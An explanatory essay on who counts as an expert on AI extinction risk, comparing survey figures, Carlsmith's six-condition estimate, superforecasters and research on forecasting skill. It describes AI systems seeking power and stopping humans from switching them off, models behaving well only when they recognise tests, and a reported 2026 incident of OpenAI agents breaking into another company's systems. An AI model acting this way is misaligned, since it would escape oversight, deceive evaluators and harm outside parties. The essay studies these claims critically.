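# Who counts as an expert on AI extinction risk, and what expert agreement would show

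## Why it is hard to say who the experts are

Extinction risk from AI is the probability that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. AI developers have argued about it for decades, mostly among themselves. The argument reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused such companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

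Hardly anyone who reads an estimate of AI extinction risk can check it, so the usual advice is to ask the experts. But the answer depends heavily on which experts one asks. Researchers who had published in leading AI venues gave a median of 5% in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 0.38% in the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. Attendees of a 2026 summit of AI safety leaders gave 25%, according to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

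The highest of these figures is more than sixty times the lowest, but the groups answered different questions. Grace and colleagues asked about AI causing extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date. The superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. The summit's attendees estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the gap would remain if all three groups had answered the same question. The figures also change over time. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, repeated it in December 2024 and got a median of 10%, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem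 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

### The basic terms

An expert is someone who knows considerably more about a subject than most people do and can use that knowledge to answer new questions about it. People also use the word for anyone who has the outward signs of such knowledge, such as a professorship or a job at a well-known laboratory. In settled fields, mostly the same people fit both meanings, but on extinction risk only the outward signs are easy to see.

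An expert pool is the group whose opinions someone counts as expert on a question. For AI extinction risk, one candidate pool is AI researchers, who publish on or build AI systems, whether or not they have ever studied the risks. Another is AI safety researchers, whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI. Some writers call the pool a "reference class of experts", which is easy to confuse with a reference class of events, the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates how often something will happen. An insurer can price fire cover using the record of past fires, but a forecaster of AI extinction has no such record and has to use other kinds of events. Species that died out after a more capable species arrived would suggest a high probability of extinction, while new technologies that people once feared would suggest a low one.

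Extinction differs from loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses extinction in the strict biological sense, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Loss of control, or disempowerment, means that humans can no longer decide their own future, though they may live on. Estimates for the two can differ widely. In the discussion under the summit survey, a commenter quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that even if AI systems took over, literal extinction within the following 300 years would be only about 25% likely. Another participant mostly agrees with him and puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Together, these figures imply roughly a 9% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction, but a headline could report the same participant's estimate as 35%.

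P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will lead to extinction or a comparable disaster. People often give it without a time frame or a definition. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Its list of estimates runs from 99.99%, given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to that of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues' *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025) cites Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher and Nobel laureate, for a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within one decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International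 Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Without the time frames, these two estimates would look like the same view. Hinton has also said that anyone who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Measuring someone's calibration takes many forecasts, so an observer can learn almost nothing about it from one forecast of one event.

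A consensus is agreement among nearly all members of a pool on a stated claim. The 2023 median of 5% was only the middle answer, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so "AI researchers think the risk is 5%" describes a view that many of them did not hold. Yes-or-no answers can hide even more disagreement. Three of the five academics who contributed to the article by Snoswell and colleagues answered "no" when asked whether AI poses an existential risk, but a "no" could mean one chance in a million or 3%.

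Deferring means adopting a view because someone more competent holds it, without having settled the arguments oneself. Everyone constantly defers to experts such as pharmacists and structural engineers, and would be worse off otherwise. But a person first has to decide who is more competent, and on AI extinction risk that decision is most of the difficulty.

### The argument for extinction risk and the reasons for doubt

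The argument that advanced AI could kill everyone starts from the companies' aim of building systems that surpass humans at nearly every task. Engineers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply read off which goals a system has ended up with. A slightly wrong goal does little damage in a weak system, but with a very capable one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In the standard illustration, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible and concluded that it could eventually turn the whole Earth into paper clip factories, a case retold in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. The AI would not need to be malicious. Humans occupy space and materials that it could use, and they might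 switch it off before it finished, so a system pursuing almost any large goal would have a reason to stop them. If it were much better than humans at planning, hacking and biology, it might succeed, perhaps with an engineered virus, and if AI systems were by then designing their own successors, people might have little time to notice. More directly, a person could use AI to make the weapon. People who find the argument convincing can point to the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems to solve a problem. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) connects this episode with their older fears.

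Doubters dispute different steps in the argument. Some object that killing everyone would be very hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that because people live scattered over the globe and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, an AI-driven process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to reach the survivors. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the virus scenario. In Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he says that a pathogen depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that failure is more likely, since "otherwise, drug design would be very easy". Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2025 that safeguards in command systems at present prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons,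 but that this could change if militaries build AI into the decision chain. Others doubt that AI would have the necessary goals. Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that some members of a 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before AI could kill even a tenth of humanity. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to how the claim itself is framed, on the grounds that nobody has said what would prove it wrong.

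These doubts apply to different claims. The point about scattered survivors is a reason to doubt extinction, but little reason to doubt loss of control. RAND's finding concerns present command systems, whereas the argument for extinction is about future ones. Khlaaf's objection, if it holds, is a reason to doubt any confident estimate, including very low ones.

### The layperson's predicament

Suppose a reader wants to settle only the step about the virus. Xing thinks it would probably fail. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that he finds it "very easy" to imagine a much smarter system tricking a human into building and releasing a virus. To judge who is right, the reader would have to know how laboratories make pathogens, and what a system far more capable than any existing one could do about the obstacles Xing lists. Laypeople turn to experts because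 they lack this knowledge, yet they seem to need it to judge which experts are competent. Xing's two doctorates help with only part of the question, because they bear on how hard the work is for human scientists, and the dispute is about a system that might be much better at it.

Asking the groups about each other does not help a layperson much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. A safety researcher can take this as a reason to discount their views. In the 2023 survey, however, about 55% of the researchers who answered a question about the source of people's concerns over future AI risks thought they came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a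 security researcher who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". Each side thinks the other has failed to understand something, and a layperson who cannot judge the original arguments cannot judge these claims either. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has proposed indirect tests for people in this position, such as looking at track records and at what a speaker stands to gain.

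In most areas of life, institutions have already judged who the experts are. A patient who cannot read a chest X-ray does not need to assess the radiologist's reasoning. Doctors agree on who belongs to the profession, and its boards test candidates on images whose diagnoses are already known. Practicing radiologists continue to learn which of their readings were wrong from biopsies, operations and the later course of the illness, at least when someone tells them the results.

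AI extinction risk has no agreed profession, and the people who ask to be heard on it come from machine learning, forecasting, computer security, biology and philosophy. No exam could identify the experts, because nobody knows the correct answers. Grace and colleagues concede that there are "no established methods" for making good judgements about the future of AI. Forecasters also get no feedback, since extinction has never happened and nobody would be left to correct them if it did. Survival would reveal little about who forecasts well. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 25%, another gives it 0.4%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 75% chance and the second gave it 99.6%, so the evidence would favour the lower forecast by a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1, which would barely distinguish skill from luck.

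### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about who counts as an expert often mix up who knows most, who is most likely to be right, and whose view should guide policy, though these can be different people.

Knowledge of AI extinction risk is spread across several fields. Someone who trains large models knows how they behave and what they still fail at. An AI safety researcher has probably spent more time studying whether a trained system's goals can go wrong unnoticed, and a virologist knows what it takes to make a disease spread. Who knows most therefore depends on which part of the argument is in doubt.

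Knowing more about a subject also does not guarantee better predictions about it. Grace and colleagues describe their own respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and they cite earlier findings that subject-matter experts forecast poorly. The organisers of the 2022 tournament built their design around this difference. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups "with distinctive claims to knowledge": specialists in fields that bear on existential risk, and superforecasters, whose record of accuracy covers short time horizons. That record may not carry over to an event without precedent. People who already think AI very dangerous are more likely to take up safety work, so a high average risk estimate among safety researchers partly reflects who chose the job. This selection effect is a reason to distrust the average as a measure of the risk, but it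 does not show that the researchers' arguments are bad.

Policy depends on how much risk is tolerable, what people would gain by running it, and who would bear the loss, as well as on how probable the harm is. Skill at forecasting confers no special authority on the first three questions. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. Survey respondents also disagree about what should follow from their estimates. In the December 2024 survey, where the median estimate was 10%, 34% of respondents said that faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said slower progress would, and 29% preferred the current speed. The journal Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*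 complained that talk of doomsday lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation. This objection concerns who gets to decide, so it would hold even if the executives' probabilities were right.

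## What an expert on AI extinction risk would need to know

The claim that AI will kill everyone contains at least five smaller claims: that companies or governments will build systems far more capable than people by a given date, that the systems will pursue goals of their own, that those goals will be wrong and training will not correct them, that people and institutions will fail to stop the systems, and that the result will leave no survivors. Different specialists know about each claim, and hardly anyone has worked on all five.

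### The five claims and the people who study them

Machine learning researchers know what present systems can do and where they fail, so they are the obvious people to ask when far more capable ones will arrive, but most of them work on the next improvement and few study where the technology will be in thirty years. Economists can estimate how long companies can keep paying for larger computers, but not how much more capable AI will become as a result. Historians of technology know how often confident predictions about earlier inventions came true, but those inventions did not help design their successors, as AI might.

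Whether such systems would pursue goals of their own is partly a question for philosophers, because people disagree about what it means for a machine to have a goal. Much of the worry depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this claim establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. A philosopher can find a gap like this by analysing the argument, but finding out what a trained system will do takes experiments, and results from today's systems may not hold for much stronger ones.

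AI safety researchers know most about the third claim, that the goals are wrong and training does not correct them. A system that could tell training from real use might behave well only while its developers were watching. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this kind of awareness as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Safety researchers can look for this awareness in existing models, but they have no special knowledge of whether a company would release a system it had doubts about. That depends on competition, liability and regulation, which economists and lawyers know more about.

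Computer security specialists know how intruders get into a network and stay hidden, but nearly all their experience is with human intruders. Political scientists study how governments respond to crises and whether rival states keep agreements. They can cite cases of restraint, such as human cloning, which countries have mostly avoided, and nuclear power, which some countries cut back after accidents. However, an AI system might try to prevent its operators from shutting it down, which nuclear reactors do not do.

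For the last claim, virologists and nuclear weapons specialists know what existing weapons do and how hard they are to make, but they can't tell from this what a much more capable designer could make. The people who put forward the extinction argument often lack that knowledge of weapons. In a CNN story that Scripps News carried, Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons.

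### A calculation with six conditions

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put numbers on a series of claims much like these. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as scientific research or political strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith gave six conditions for such systems to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier conditions hold, so he could multiply them:

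0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the result. When he used low and high values for the six conditions, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the conditions. Treating the first two conditions as certain and keeping his original figures for the other four would give 9.9%.

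His result is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which he defines roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Humans could survive such an event, so his result isn't a probability of extinction. The probabilities of his first five conditions, which end with the permanent disempowerment of practically everyone, multiply to 5.4%. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within 300 years. Applying his estimate would lower the 5.4% to about 1.4%, which would include some extinctions after 2070.

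In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters for their probabilities for the same conditions. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The last column of the table uses five of Carlsmith's figures and the superforecasters' figure for the remaining condition.

| Condition (each assumes those above it) | Original figure | Superforecasters' figure | Product if only this figure changes |
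|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than versions that will but still look worth using | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| They permanently disempower practically all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
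| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the three conditions about building the systems, and much lower probabilities to the conditions about what would happen afterwards. Using their figure for the fifth condition alone would cut his result to an eighth. Using their figure for the last condition alone would cut it by more than half, but Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to them there because he considers that condition largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. It requires a judgement about what makes the future valuable, and a good forecasting record doesn't qualify someone to make that judgement.

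Superforecasters are generalists, but Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from individuals, several of whom estimated probabilities in areas they knew well. An academic computer scientist put the first condition above 99%, which would raise the product to just under 8%. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave the third condition 70%, for a product of 9%. Thorstad gave that condition 0.1%, which would lower the product to roughly 1 in 8,000.

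A low estimate for one condition can change the result by a much larger factor than a high one can. The six probabilities are multiplied together, so raising the third or fifth from 40% to 100% multiplies the result by 2.5, to about 13%. No change to a single condition can take it higher, while a low enough figure for any of the six brings it close to zero. Estimates for the fifth condition differ widely. The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo's 95% gives a result of 12%, the superforecasters' 5% gives 0.6% and Thorstad's 0.5% gives about 0.06%. Political scientists, military officers and computer security specialists probably know most about whether people could still regain control at that point, but Carlsmith's reviewers were mostly philosophers and people who work on AI.

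### When there is more than one route to disaster

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can understate the risk. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six conditions must hold, with Nate Soares's view that any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low".

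Carlsmith accepts part of this objection. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. He therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't count catastrophes in which people use AI against other people.

The way people assign probabilities can also bias the product. They may not fully imagine that the earlier conditions have come true. For instance, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would be evidence that safeguards and governments were working badly, and so a reason to expect a worse response to the next failure. People also hesitate to give any single stage a very high probability. Six stages at 90% each multiply to only 53%, so a person who never goes above 90% can't reach a higher product, however convincing they find the argument.

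The superforecasters' answers give this worry some support. Their medians for the six conditions multiply to about 0.2%, but they put the probability that all six hold at 1%. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products.

In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that not splitting a claim into conditions can hide how many things must all go wrong. To check whether the number of conditions had affected his answer, he also tried a version with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

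An argument for extinction risk can be divided into more or fewer stages. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses one with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise contains everything that safety researchers, political scientists and virologists might disagree about, so a reader who doubts it won't know which experts to ask.

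Eric Xing, the machine learning professor who is also trained in microbiology, addresses one step in the argument for extinction risk. Scripps News reports that he compared making a deadly virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. He added that the blueprints of chemical weapons are already on the internet, and that laws, policing and supply chain controls keep people from using them. Xing's scientific training supports his point about the difficulty of making a virus much more than his point about these safeguards. The latter also assumes that whatever stops human criminals would stop a far more capable system.

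Suppose Xing is right that no AI could make such a virus. If a virus were the only way to kill everyone, the risk would fall to zero. But if a virus and one other, independent method each had a 30% chance of success, a hostile system that tried both would have a 51% chance, and ruling out the virus would still leave 30%.

Soares's argument depends on there being other routes. He told CNN that the AI he worries about could "start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. Xing calls this kind of appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates. Specialists can only rule out routes that somebody has described, and Soares expects a superintelligence to find others. More microbiology wouldn't settle this, because the two disagree about who has the burden of proof.

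### Whether combining fields is an expertise

To give a useful probability for one stage, a specialist needs to understand the earlier stages well enough to imagine the world they would produce. A political scientist who estimates the fifth condition has to assume that very capable systems exist, that companies want them, that safe ones are hard to build and that some have already done enormous damage. If she pictures an ordinary industrial accident instead, she will answer a different question.

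An expert on AI extinction risk needs what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field's work as its practitioners do. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) distinguishes this from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their research. In one test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist both answered technical questions about the field, and most of the physicists who read the answers couldn't tell who was who. People gain this fluency mainly by talking with practitioners for a long time. Reading papers is a poor substitute, because outsiders often don't know which papers the field takes seriously.

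Nobody is likely to contribute to machine learning, virology and political science in one career. Becoming fluent in all three is more realistic, though it would take years. Such a person could notice when a virologist's answer assumes a human designer, or when a safety researcher assumes governments will be slow, and could take the question back to the right specialist. The specialists could test this fluency, much as the physicists tested Collins.

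But a fluent person may still be bad at turning what the specialists say into one probability. In some fields, this is a recognised skill. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors combine the failure rates of pumps and valves with estimates of operator error to get the chance of a damaged core. Pumps and valves fail often enough to count, so many of the numbers in the calculation are based on observed failures. Carlsmith had no such counts for any of his six conditions, and forecasters of AI extinction get no feedback on the final answer either. So combining fields can be an expertise, but for AI extinction, outsiders can check only how well someone understands the specialists.

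People who skip the combining and compare themselves with "the experts" still have to choose a group. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, argued in the 2014 post *Is My View Contrarian?* that one has to decide which experts a view is unusual among before asking whether to trust it. For the danger from advanced AI, he considered experts on AI. A reader objected that the claim is also about humanity's long-term future. The reader thought that politicians, historians, economists and philosophers all had some claim to expertise on that future, and that superforecasters were perhaps the best candidates.

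Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 on his blog *Cold Takes* that there was no established field to consult. He was writing mainly about when AI would transform the world, but the same holds for whether it would kill everyone. AI researchers build systems, which is a different job from forecasting their long-run effects on the world. Climate scientists, by contrast, have shared models that they can test against long records. Karnofsky's claim is weaker now, since governments have set up AI safety institutes and many more people publish on AI risk. But these people still mostly study parts of the question and have no agreed method for combining the parts.

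### Two attempts to ask a wider group

In late 2025, researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere consulted 272 people from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The study had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them. To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a policy think tank or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants included risk managers from banks, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors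 and government policymakers.

For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. If organisations took no further measures against AI risks, participants estimated an average chance of catastrophe of 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With cost-effective efforts by governments and companies to reduce the risks, that estimate fell to 12%, but the average was still at least 5% for every risk.

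These numbers are weak evidence about extinction, because the study counted as a catastrophe either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. In an earlier forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, estimates of the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%.

Participants rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. This kept people within their expertise, but it may also have raised the ratings, since people who choose to work on a risk are often more worried about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually concerned. The order changed when all participants could choose their top three concerns from the whole list. Overreliance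 on AI came eighth, although the people who rated its severity had ranked it twentieth.

The study included experts from well outside AI research, but a virologist at an ordinary laboratory wouldn't have qualified without some work on AI. It also divided the subject by type of harm, with separate entries for weapons, misinformation and unemployment, whereas the extinction argument consists of steps that depend on one another. Multiplying the 24 figures wouldn't produce a probability of extinction. They aren't even enough to calculate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens, because the risks are likely to be correlated and the researchers didn't ask about them jointly.

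The other attempt surveyed people who know about weapons, armies and governments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) presents a survey of American national security professionals, including retired generals and admirals and former under secretaries. The institute, a think tank, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and asked 70 questions. The median respondent's best guess was that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2032, with 90% confidence that it would arrive by 2040. If we treat artificial general intelligence as equivalent to Carlsmith's systems, which is only roughly right, putting this 90% into his calculation would raise his product to about 7%.

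A third of the respondents expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050, which could still leave more than 99% of humanity alive. The median estimate was therefore below 5%. Even so, 61% thought the probability of a catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would accept for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

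Specialists also answered questions on their own subjects. Of the 25 experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons who did so, 70% expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapon development within three years. They could be right even if Xing is also right to doubt that AI could make a virus that kills everyone, because their forecast includes much less deadly weapons and weapons made by people.

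The respondents drew on their own experience of government when judging whether institutions would stop dangerous systems. In written answers, several complained that senior officials lack technical knowledge and depend on the companies to explain what AI can do. This supports a higher figure for Carlsmith's fifth condition than the superforecasters gave, but the complaints describe officials before a crisis, and governments sometimes learn quickly during one.

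The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the survey. The respondents also answered before the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that they had lost control of some of their models. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, is sure these incidents would have influenced the results.

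## Whether anyone can become skilled at predicting an unprecedented event

Psychologists have studied which professions learn to make reliable judgments. Their findings suggest which parts of the argument for AI extinction risk a person could have learned to predict.

### When experience makes people better judges

Psychologists who studied experts used to disagree, some reporting remarkable skill and others poor judgment. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the disagreement to the tasks each side studied. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. The experts who did well mostly judged things rather than people's behaviour, met the same kind of problem repeatedly, and found out whether they had been right,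 whereas the others usually faced one-off cases that kept changing, with little feedback.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who studied the successful intuitions of fire commanders, agree in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and a person must have practised long enough, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can tell that an infant has a life-threatening infection before blood tests come back positive. Stock pickers lack reliable cues, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

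Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this skill. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt sure of them. People who have mastered some tasks can also feel confident about others they haven't mastered. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An AI researcher who is asked what governments would do may similarly feel confident without having the skill to predict it.

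Kahneman and Klein were writing about judgments that come to mind without calculation. A person with no relevant experience may still work out the right answer from a good theory, as engineers do for a new type of bridge.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

WNYC's *The Guessing Game* reports that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years. He asked them about subjects inside and outside their fields. A typical question was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years, and the experts gave each outcome a probability. He collected about 28,000 predictions by one count and 82,361 by another, presumably because the larger figure counts the three probabilities separately.

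According to Cato Unbound, the average expert did only slightly better than someone who knew nothing and gave each of three outcomes a probability of one third, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. A review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that about 15% of the events to which the experts gave little or no chance happened, and that about 27% of the events they considered certain did not.

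Some experts predicted better than others. Tetlock called those who drew on many ideas "foxes" and those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". According to Collins's account of *Expert Political Judgment*, when events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible", and they classed it with stock picking. Tetlock's study could not support so broad a conclusion, because the forecasts he called long-term in his 2005 book mostly covered three to five years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains.

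Tetlock also collected a few forecasts for 25 years ahead, which he could score by 2022. In 1988 and 1997 he asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, graded the answers mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Over all the periods, specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is not a meaningful difference.

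Specialists can sometimes predict decades ahead better than other people, at least on a subject where countries leave signs of their plans. The evidence is thin, since only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. It is also almost useless for very small probabilities. The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Estimates of 4% and 0.04% would both round to zero on that scale, and the dispute over AI extinction is partly about differences like that one.

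### Which parts of the extinction argument give feedback

Forecasters get the most practice on the claim that AI will become far more capable. Developers publish benchmark scores for new models, so a forecaster can predict next year's scores, see how close she came and try again. She learns how fast the scores rise, which may differ from how fast AI becomes able to do what the argument requires.

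Safety researchers also get quick feedback on how systems behave in tests. They can predict whether a model will try to deceive its user and test that prediction within days, but the result may mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease he had predicted. AI tests could instead give false reassurance. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, every good result makes researchers more confident in training that hasn't worked.

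Evidence about whether people and institutions would stop a dangerous system arrives slowly. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is one example, but such events are few and varied, and what follows them depends on how companies and governments behave. Shanteau found that experts perform poorly at tasks like this. Warnings can also change what happens. If a forecaster predicts a disaster and companies respond with better safeguards, the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong.

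On the claim that nobody would survive, virologists get feedback only about existing pathogens, and the final outcome gives none.

Another problem with the later steps is that their probabilities are conditional. Carlsmith's fifth condition is that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, given that some had already sought power and done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Nobody can score a forecast of this until the damage has happened. A person could therefore become very good at predicting benchmarks and test results while getting almost no practice at predicting the steps on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most.

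### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that nobody's estimate of the probability of AI extinction is reliable enough for governments to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic: by pointing to past cases, a theory, or her own record.

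Narayanan and Kapoor find no past cases suitable for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that events can be unprecedented to different degrees. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but forecasters could have compared it with other withdrawals from international agreements or with forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less like any past event than a Greek exit was.

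A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No astronomer has watched an asteroid impact that endangered civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. From physics and data on nuclear weapons tests, they can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Together, these estimates give a defensible probability for such a disaster. For AI, some forecasters have instead estimated how much computation a human brain performs and assumed that a machine would need about as much to match it. This method relies on much less well-supported assumptions, and even if they held, it would not show how likely loss of control is.

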